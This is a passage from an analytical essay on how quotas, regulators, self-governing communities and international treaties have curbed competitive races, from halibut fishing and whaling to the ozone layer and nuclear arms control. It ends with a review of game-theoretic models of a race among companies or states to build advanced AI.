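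The standard laboratory design also protects punishers, because the people they punish cannot single them out for retaliation. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could retaliate against those who had punished them. They did so after about a quarter of punishments, cooperators became less willing to punish, and the groups earned less than groups with no punishment. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* reports that aggression deterred others in several laboratory studies, but that outside the laboratory aggressive people tend to become victims more often. It proposes that the result depends partly on how far people can increase their power to coerce. In most games the experimenter fixes that power in advance, whereas a state that suffers a penalty can spend years building up the means to retaliate.

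## What regulators set above the competitors have achieved

A *superordinate regulator* is a body above the competitors with authority to set limits, allocate shares or penalise breaches. It usually has to win that authority from the people it will restrain, and it sees only part of what they do, whereas an experimenter who fines a student has nobody to persuade and can see every token. Platt was still hopeful about such bodies. He cited fish and game commissions, American antitrust law, and the sheriffs and courts of frontier towns as authorities that people had created to get out of traps.

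### Fishing quotas

Canada and the United States have regulated Pacific halibut through a joint commission since 1923. For decades they set an annual catch limit and closed the season once the fleet reached it. This limited the harvest, but captains still raced one another because any fish they didn't catch would go to someone else. Owners bought faster boats, so the fleet reached the limit sooner. By the late 1980s and early 1990s, the season lasted only four to six days, according to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. Buyers had to accept frozen fish, and stocks were still declining.

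Both countries then turned to *catch shares*, which give each boat or firm a fixed percentage of the total catch. A captain with a share can fish in any week he likes, and the halibut season grew to about eight months. In the most common version, the individual transferable quota, the owner can also sell the share. The share's price depends on how many fish there will be in later years, so the owner has a reason to want the fish stock to last.

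*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared fisheries with and without transferable quotas, using records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed in 2003, but the rate among the 121 with transferable quotas was about half that of the others. The collapsed share rose by about half a percentage point a year among fisheries without these quotas, and adopting them roughly halted that rise. The paper estimated that only 9 per cent of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all of them had switched to quotas in 1970.

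However, governments do not introduce catch shares at random. They may do so where a fishery is healthy and there are profits to divide, or as an emergency measure where it is failing. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries, but Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, found that fisheries that later adopted quotas had already been developing differently from the rest. Isaksen and Richter therefore used a country's use of quotas in other fields, such as forests, water and pollution, which would make it more likely to adopt fishing quotas but would not depend on the state of its fish.

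Quotas still lowered the probability of collapse, by 7 to 8 per cent on average, but the effect appeared only about a decade after a country introduced them. After 26 years the difference was 21 per cent. Quotas had a larger effect where owners could sell them, where the law protected property well, and where the fish were valuable and bred quickly.

Catches are an imperfect guide to how many fish are left in the sea, and studies that measured the fish themselves have been less encouraging. Isaksen and Richter describe several that found catch shares had little or no effect on average stock size, though catches became steadier. This might partly explain the difference between the two kinds of study, since steadier catches fall below the 10 per cent line less often even when there are no more fish. Another explanation, from work by Christopher Costello and Corbett Grainger, is that quotas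 help only overfished stocks, so the average across all stocks hides the benefit.

The total limit may matter more for the fish than how a government divides it. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of bottom-dwelling fish off western North America, found that stocks under a single limit for the whole fleet also generally stayed within their targets, provided that the limit followed scientific advice and was enforced. *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* similarly holds that both fleet-wide limits and catch shares can protect the fish, but that catch shares earn more money. On this evidence, an enforced limit protects the stock even if it is not divided into shares, though dividing it ends the race to catch the fish.

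Enforcing a fishing quota means weighing the fish that boats land, reading their logbooks and sometimes putting observers on board. Penalties range from fines to the loss of a licence. New Zealand charges boats for fish they land above their quota, which works like the tax on an extra cow. But fishermen can throw unwanted fish overboard before anybody weighs them, and a quota gives them more reason to do so. In *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, Copeland and Taylor model a government that must allow for this temptation to cheat when it sets its rules, so a resource may get much weaker protection than the law suggests.

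All this depends on a government with authority over the boats. On the high seas, international commissions set limits that their members were supposed to enforce on their own fleets. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that compliance under eleven such commissions was poor for most of their history. Most of the countries that broke the rules could have afforded to police their fleets, but saw little point when others were likely to ignore the rules. In the 1970s, coastal states began claiming control of the sea up to 200 miles from shore. That replaced many competing governments with one, and Downs and colleagues call the change a dramatic improvement. Overfishing continued, however. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that about 35 per cent of the stocks it assessed were overfished, compared with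 10 per cent in 1974.

### Whom the regulator serves

An industry has reason to influence any regulator powerful enough to restrain it. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this was the norm, because a firm has much more at stake in a rule than any single member of the public.

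Many of the people harmed by overfishing have not been born yet. *Property Rights, Regulatory Capture, and Exploitation of Natural Resources* (Costello and Grainger, 2018) describes the regulator as standing between today's fishermen and tomorrow's. Suppose that cutting this year's catch by 100 tonnes would add 10 tonnes to every later year's. A boat owner with a permanent 10 per cent share of the catch would lose 10 tonnes now but gain 1 tonne a year for as long as they fished, and could sell the share for more when they stopped. An owner without a share would also have to catch less now but would have no claim on the later fish, and so would press the regulator not to lower the limit.

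In an earlier version of the paper, from 2015, Costello and Grainger also studied a worldwide set of fisheries and found that regulators set significantly more cautious limits where firms held strong individual rights, especially for stocks with a history of overfishing. If their explanation is right, the industry influences the regulator whether or not firms hold such rights, but strong rights lead it to push for more cautious limits.

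This does not fully solve the problem, because quota owners may want a healthy stock but also want to keep newcomers out, or may lease their quota to working fishermen and live elsewhere. Another approach is to take part of the decision away from the industry. In the United States, people from the fishing industry sit on the regional councils that propose catch limits, but since 2007 the law has forbidden the councils to set limits higher than their scientific advisers recommend.

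### Villages that govern themselves

Elinor Ostrom's experiments on talk and fines favoured rules that players had chosen themselves. Her earlier book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), described real communities that had kept pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems going, in some cases for centuries, without privatising them or handing them to a central government.

The summer grazing above Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, is the closest match to Hardin's pasture. A rule dating from 1517 forbids any villager to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. Breaches are easy to detect because the cows all go up together and anyone can count them. The village also got around the second-order dilemma by letting the official who fined offenders keep half of each fine, so he profited from punishing them.

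About 100 fishermen at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they drew up a list of fishing sites, spaced so that nets at one would not block the fish from another. Each September they draw lots for a starting site, and every boat moves one site along each day, so that everyone gets a turn at the best ones. A fisherman who takes someone else's site will meet that day's user there in the morning. Ostrom reported that there were few breaches and that the fishermen dealt with them at the local coffee house.

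These cases refute the claim that only an outside ruler can save a commons. They are weaker evidence against Platt's view, since he noted that hunters and fishermen often supported the commissions that restricted them. In both places the users themselves act as an authority, with rules and penalties. They also relied on the state to some extent. At Alanya they deposited their list with the mayor and the local police, and one condition Ostrom found in successful cases was that governments recognised the users' right to organise.

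Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so on their own they are weak evidence of how often such arrangements succeed. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries where larger and more divided groups never agreed on rules. A 2010 review of 91 later studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found good support for the conditions she had identified, including clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences. Her cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, each within a single country. Competing governments have no authority above them with which to lodge an agreement, as a fishery can with a local mayor.

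### Whaling before and after the moratorium

Whaling countries tried to govern themselves on a much larger commons. Fifteen governments, most of them with whaling industries, signed the 1946 convention that set up the International Whaling Commission. The commission limited the Antarctic catch, but for years it set one total for all fleets, so they raced for shares of it as the halibut boats did. It counted the catch in "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales or six of the smaller sei whales. As the blue whales ran out, whalers filled the limit with fin whales and then with sei whales.

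Any member of the International Whaling Commission could escape a new limit by objecting to it within 90 days. Until 1972, the inspectors on a whaling ship came from the ship's own country, and Soviet crews took advantage of this to underreport their catches. According to figures that former Soviet scientists later helped to reconstruct, the Soviet Union killed about 534,000 whales between 1948 and 1979 and failed to report nearly 179,000 of them. In the southern hemisphere, it reported fewer than 3,000 humpbacks and killed more than 48,000. Platt's complaint that the commission had no "teeth" referred to open competition between the Soviet Union and Japan, but the commission also had no reliable way to detect hidden catches. Large-scale Soviet cheating fell sharply after 1972, when members began putting observers on one another's ships.

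In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7 to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. It could do so because countries with no whalers, or none left, had joined and now outnumbered the whaling countries. In a sense this reversed the whaling industry's capture of the commission, though Japan and its opponents have each accused the other of recruiting friendly members.

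Most countries that voted for the moratorium on commercial whaling lost nothing by it. Norway objected and has hunted commercially since 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It kept killing whales under scientific research permits, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The only penalty that changed a major whaling country's behaviour thus came from another government. The United States could use that threat only once, because it soon closed those grounds to Japan anyway to make room for its own boats.

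Humpback whales in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s but had recovered to an estimated 25,000 by 2019, close to their number before whaling. Antarctic blue whales had reached only about 2,300 by 1998, roughly 1 per cent of their former number. The moratorium does not account for all of the recovery, because the commission had already banned the hunting of both species in these waters in the 1960s. By 1982 little also remained of the Antarctic industry, which had killed most of the whales it depended on.

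### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a more dispersed harm. Companies used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed first, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

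The Montreal Protocol changed governments' incentives in two ways. First, it restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. With few members, these restrictions would have mattered little, but staying out became more expensive with each country that joined. A government that preferred to stay out while others did could therefore prefer to join once the others had joined, as in a trust dilemma. Second, from 1990, richer members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories.

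Countries report their own production, but atmospheric measurements provide a check on those reports. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although nobody had reported making any. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced about half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back without any court having fined anyone.

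Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Industry replaced many of the banned gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well.

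### Do treaties only ask for what is easy?

Several scholars of international law, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states keep most of their agreements even though almost nobody punishes breaches. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or changes beyond a government's control, and recommended advice and assistance instead of sanctions.

Downs and colleagues replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in her district than in one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras now play easier pieces. Similarly, if governments choose to sign only treaties that require little, they will comply well without enforcement, and their record will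 not show what would happen under a demanding treaty.

This is a selection problem, and addressing it requires a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's *depth*, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain from cutting them, but each gains more by cheating. The countries can sustain a cut of 5 per cent if each responds to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the cuts. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain cuts beyond about 37 per cent.

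The best example is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from 3 to 30 times the limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which cost money to fit and reduced cargo space. Almost every owner complied. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, but not what it had discharged at night in mid-ocean. Ports could also detain ships that broke the new rules, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Violations became easier to detect at the same time as penalties became stronger, so it is unclear from this case which change mattered more.

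The Montreal Protocol fits the argument of Downs and colleagues less neatly. They cited research from the early 1990s suggesting that the treaty only recorded reductions countries were already willing to make, and they noted that most of the early cuts came before ratification. This may well be true of the first version, but it is harder to believe of a complete phase-out in nearly 200 countries, many of which were increasing their use of CFCs at the time. However, the trade restrictions and payments that supported the phase-out are what Downs and colleagues would have predicted for a deeper treaty. The case also partly supports the Chayeses. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, other governments helped pay to close its CFC plants instead of punishing it, and production stopped in 2000.

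The objection therefore makes high compliance weaker evidence that treaties work, but it does not show that they achieve nothing. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed American environmental enforcement and likewise concluded that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions.

### Battleships and cruisers

Arms treaties usually have no regulator. The competitors set the limits, watch one another, and can punish a violation only by ceasing to comply themselves.

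Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They agreed to build hardly any new battleships for ten years, and the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens. Downs and colleagues call the treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, and the one with the most compliance problems.

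The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. All five navies promptly started building cruisers close to the maximum size, including some that had planned smaller ones. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit their cruisers, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits on its navy lapsed at the end of 1936.

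No inspectors visited the shipyards, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's breaches. Downs and colleagues list several ships that exceeded their limits, including the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser, each about 20 per cent over its announced size, and two American carriers. They also list the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan was no longer bound by the treaty when it began building the ship in 1937. Without the *Yamato*, the breaches look more like a series of modest overruns than wholesale deceit. The larger failure was that the competition moved, legally, to ships the treaty did not limit.

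### Two bans with opposite results

The Soviet Union and the United States joined both the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Neither agreement created an inspectorate or meaningful penalties. Both countries complied with the test ban, but the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale.

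An atmospheric explosion releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect with aircraft, and satellites can see the flash. Underground tests are easier to confuse with earthquakes. The negotiators had tried to ban those too, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty therefore banned only tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory, and both moved their testing underground. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, since neither had signed the treaty.

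Platt praised the treaty as a side agreement that had benefited everybody for ten years, and he was right about its benefit to public health. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air had nearly doubled by the mid-1960s and has declined since. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race.

A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory and needs no tests visible from space. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, so it had to change little to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed too, but within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, to secretly expand its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and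 foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Members can report suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after a defector had described the programme to the British.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans also had a secret weapons programme. If his superiors believed this too, they were in something like Plous's perceptual dilemma, and inspections might have reassured them. But they may equally have wanted an advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention now has more than 180 member countries but still no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching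 cheats.

### Nuclear limits, to 2026

The first agreements on long-range nuclear weapons support Downs and colleagues' suspicion that states agree to do what they already plan to do. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers when the United States was building no new land-based ones. It left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile. The next agreement, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

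Later treaties made deeper cuts. The START treaty of 1991 reduced long-range launchers by about 30 per cent and their warheads by about 40 per cent. But the Soviet Union collapsed that year, and its successor might have cut its forces without a treaty. Downs and colleagues compare crediting a treaty with such cuts to crediting NATO with the change in Germany's behaviour after the Second World War.

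New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. SIPRI's estimates of deployed warheads are higher because they include bombs stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes how verification broke down. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, but their compliance became harder to check.

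The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump gave no formal reply, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump had called it a bad deal that Russia was grossly violating. A senior American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) also objected that the treaty included only one other nuclear power and did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China's build-up. On this view, the arms race had already moved outside the treaty's limits, as it did with the cruisers.

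*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under the present conditions. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to limiting weapons.

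The end of the treaty does not prove that either country is racing. Experts cited by Reuters thought each could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years, mainly by loading more onto existing missiles. SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 describe the month before the treaty ended, so they cannot show whether either country has since begun to do this. Without inspections, outsiders and the two governments will find it harder to tell, and each government may then plan for the worst.

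### Many competitors or few

Platt thought it might be easier to set up an authority over many competitors than over two or three, because a large group can deal more easily with the special pleading of one strong member. For example, if decisions need a three-quarters majority, one opponent can block a group of three, where he has a third of the votes, but not a group of five, where he has a fifth.

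Mancur Olson had argued nearly the opposite in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He held that small groups should organise more easily, because each member gets a larger share of any benefit and notices who is not contributing. The two claims do not quite contradict each other, since Olson was explaining who contributes to a common good and Platt who can be outvoted. The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter most.

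| Case | Parties | How others detect a breach | What a breach costs | Where competition went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National fishing quotas | Many boats under one government | Landings, logbooks, observers | Fines, charges, lost licences | Faster boats; discarded fish |
| Whaling commission | 15 signatories, now nearly 90 members | The ship's own country until 1972, then foreign observers | Nothing from the commission; American pressure | Smaller species; "scientific" whaling |
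| Montreal Protocol | 24 countries and the EEC, now all UN members | National reports, air measurements | Possible loss of trade and aid | Gases that warm the climate |
| Washington treaty | 5 | No inspections | Rivals may build more | Cruisers |
| Test ban | 3, later more than 100 | Air samples, satellites | Rivals may test again | Underground tests |
| Biological weapons | More than 180 | Mostly defectors and accidents | A complaint open to veto | Secret laboratories |
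| New START | 2 | Inspections and data until the 2020s, satellites | The other side may stop too | Shorter-range weapons |

The table partly supports Platt. The whaling commission and the ozone treaty created bodies that can outvote a member, while no authority has ever stood above the two nuclear superpowers. But the whaling majority could not bind Norway or Japan, because a member that loses a vote may object or leave. The World Trade Organization has more than 160 members and can authorise retaliation unless they unanimously refuse, but since 2019 the United States has kept the organization's appeals court from working by blocking the appointment of judges. Having many members helped these bodies pass rules more than it helped them impose those rules on strong members.

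Two parties can also create an authority when the stakes are modest. The halibut commission set up by the United States and Canada has lasted more than a century, but the two countries have a worse record with salmon. *Fisheries regulatory regimes and resilience to climate change* cites their dispute over Pacific salmon as an example of how cooperation suffers when environmental changes shift fish stocks unexpectedly.

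The number of states in a treaty may differ from the number of competitors it has to control. Fewer than 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, so the Montreal Protocol had a small industry to control despite its many members. Downs and colleagues suggest that a large membership may be a disadvantage, because states that want a demanding agreement may do better to leave out those that would often break it. Many of the most demanding agreements have few members.

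Going from two parties to three has so far made nuclear limits harder to negotiate. China says it will not join until Russia and the United States have substantially cut their much larger arsenals, and Russia responds to American demands about China by asking for limits on Britain and France. An analyst quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) says that arms agreements are much more complicated with more than two major powers. This does not contradict Platt, since three is still within his "two or three", but it does suggest that adding competitors one at a time could make matters worse before making them better.

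These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of the number of parties. The closest comparison is between the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had many more members. The Soviet Union kept the test ban but broke the convention. The ability to detect a breach explains that difference better than the number of parties does.

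## What formal models say about the AI race

The competition to build advanced AI is only a few years old, so researchers cannot study decades of quotas and treaties as they can for fisheries and nuclear weapons. They have instead used formal models to work out when companies or governments would race and when racing would leave them all worse off. A race is a trap only when both are true, and the models differ on when that happens.

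Most of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do all intellectual work at least as well as the best people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers in racing to build superintelligence. Two of them, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, are familiar from past arms races. The new danger is that people might lose control of the AI. This would harm the winner as well as the loser, so even a selfish competitor has some reason to slow down.

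### Two early models

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

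Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the follower's, and neither would get anything from the other's victory. If the leader chose a safety level of 1, the follower could win with a level just below 0.7. To be sure of winning, the leader has to lower its level to 0.3, where the follower could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If each team would get half as much from a rival's safe victory as from its own, the follower has less reason to take risks, and the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6. Both teams would still do better if both chose full safety, so this race is a trap. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know how capable the others are.

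In work published in 2019 and 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues asked which habits would spread among many developers who copy whatever pays best. Suppose that a large prize is close, and that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1.5(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that *p* is above one third. But an unsafe developer paired with a safe one always finishes first, so safe conduct takes over only when *p* is above about 78 per cent. There are therefore three regions:

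- below 33 per cent, developers do better by taking the risk, and they take it;
- between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads;
- above 78 per cent, safe conduct is better and also spreads.

The race is a trap only when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. A penalty on all unsafe conduct would help in that range, but it would suppress useful work at lower risks and be unnecessary at higher ones. These boundaries reflect only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt bystanders, safe conduct would become better for society at a risk below 33 per cent.

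The middle region contains two games. Up to a risk of two-thirds, a developer does better by acting unsafely even when paired with a safe developer, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, safe conduct is the best response to safe conduct, as in a trust dilemma, but it is still too risky to spread without help.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

More recent writers have argued over which of these two games describes a race between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before criticising it. Advocates of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. A government that believes all this has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, since it most wants to win alone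 and most fears being the only one to hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from similar assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could overpower any army, a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that powerful would also be the worst one to lose control of. Even if its developers kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer a world without superintelligence to being the only one to build it, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

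The table gives the payoffs to one state. The first two columns come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the last from Katzke and Futerman.

| Outcome | As advocates of racing see it | If racing is riskier and winning worth less | If winning alone is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

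In the middle column, a state whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is therefore no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. The game would become a trust dilemma only if winning alone were worth a little less. They do warn readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers.

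In the last column, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low only because mutual restraint is valued at five times as much as winning alone, a valuation that advocates of racing would dispute.

### The belief that turns one game into the other

Katzke and Futerman show how a government might race despite the danger. In their example, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds the superintelligence because doing so carries the lower risk.

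The same numbers can illustrate how the two games differ. Suppose a state values keeping its independence and control of AI at 100, and values either losing control or falling under a rival's power at 0. Winning alone is worth 90, because of the 10 per cent chance of losing control. If both states race, haste raises that chance to 30 per cent and each is equally likely to win, so racing is worth 35. The value of an agreement to hold back depends on how likely the rival is to break it in secret and win.

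| Outcome | 20% chance that the rival cheats and wins | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree to hold back | 80 | 95 |
| Only this state races | 90 | 90 |
| Both race | 35 | 35 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of cheating, the state would rather win alone than have the agreement, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 5 per cent, it prefers the agreement and is in a trust dilemma. The game changes at 10 per cent, where the rival is as likely to win despite the agreement as the state is to lose control of its own AI. Inspections that make secret projects harder can therefore reassure a state that already prefers restraint, and can also make restraint the better outcome for a state that would otherwise have preferred to win.

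The agreement's value also depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. If the state expected to keep more than half of what it values under a victorious rival, the agreement would be worth more than 90 even with a 20 per cent chance of cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that a winner could dominate everyone else. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, since a follower can learn from the leader's models. Foreign spies can probably steal those models, and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the measures a nuclear power might take to protect its deterrent.

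None of this establishes what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it is unrealistic. They argue that no government is bound to race and that one government's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow. If they are right, a government that races because it expects its rival to race may help cause the race.

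### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when it is in a state's own interest to pause. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to pause or race. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* measures the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.

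Suppose the two states are equally capable and *W* is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. At the lower of the two uncertainty levels in Roussel and colleagues' diagrams, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82 per cent. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 if it pauses, so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9, because it gives the rival an 82 per cent chance of winning.

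The table applies their formulas to equally capable states in three settings.

| Setting | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Which game the two states are in depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. Below the first threshold, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the two thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma, and above the second, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Neither side of the dispute is therefore right in general.

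When one state is ahead, it may pause even though the follower is racing. This happens, for example, if the leader would win 88 per cent of the time with both pausing and *C* is 2. The leader would rather accept a 62 per cent chance of winning than add to the danger by racing. The follower races because this roughly triples its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader is worse off than if both had paused, but the follower is better off, so this is not a collective trap. Reassuring the follower would not help, because it isn't racing out of fear.

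Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as very harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are evidence that concern has grown, but they do not show how governments weigh catastrophe against victory, which is what *C* measures. The 15 per cent risk is also a judgement based on surveys of experts.

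The equations also assume that one of the two states always builds superintelligence, even if both pause, and that a paused state builds it without any risk. A real moratorium might last for decades without making superintelligence safe. A state has more reason to pause now if it is confident of winning a safe race later than if it would be giving up the prize altogether.

### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

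In the models so far, each competitor makes one choice and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any moment. They ask when profit alone would lead the companies to practise *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Their model has four parts:

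1. **Capability.** Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is all the progress it has made so far.
2. **Safety threshold.** The level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.
3. **Shared hazard.** There is no risk while both companies are at or below the threshold. If either is above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good.
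4. **Profit.** A company's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers it at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when they advance together.

Suppose both companies start exactly at the threshold. They can race for ever, or they can advance at speed *g* and never face any risk. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits, and suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*. For every dollar of current yearly profit, the two courses are worth:

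- racing together: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)
- pacing together: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

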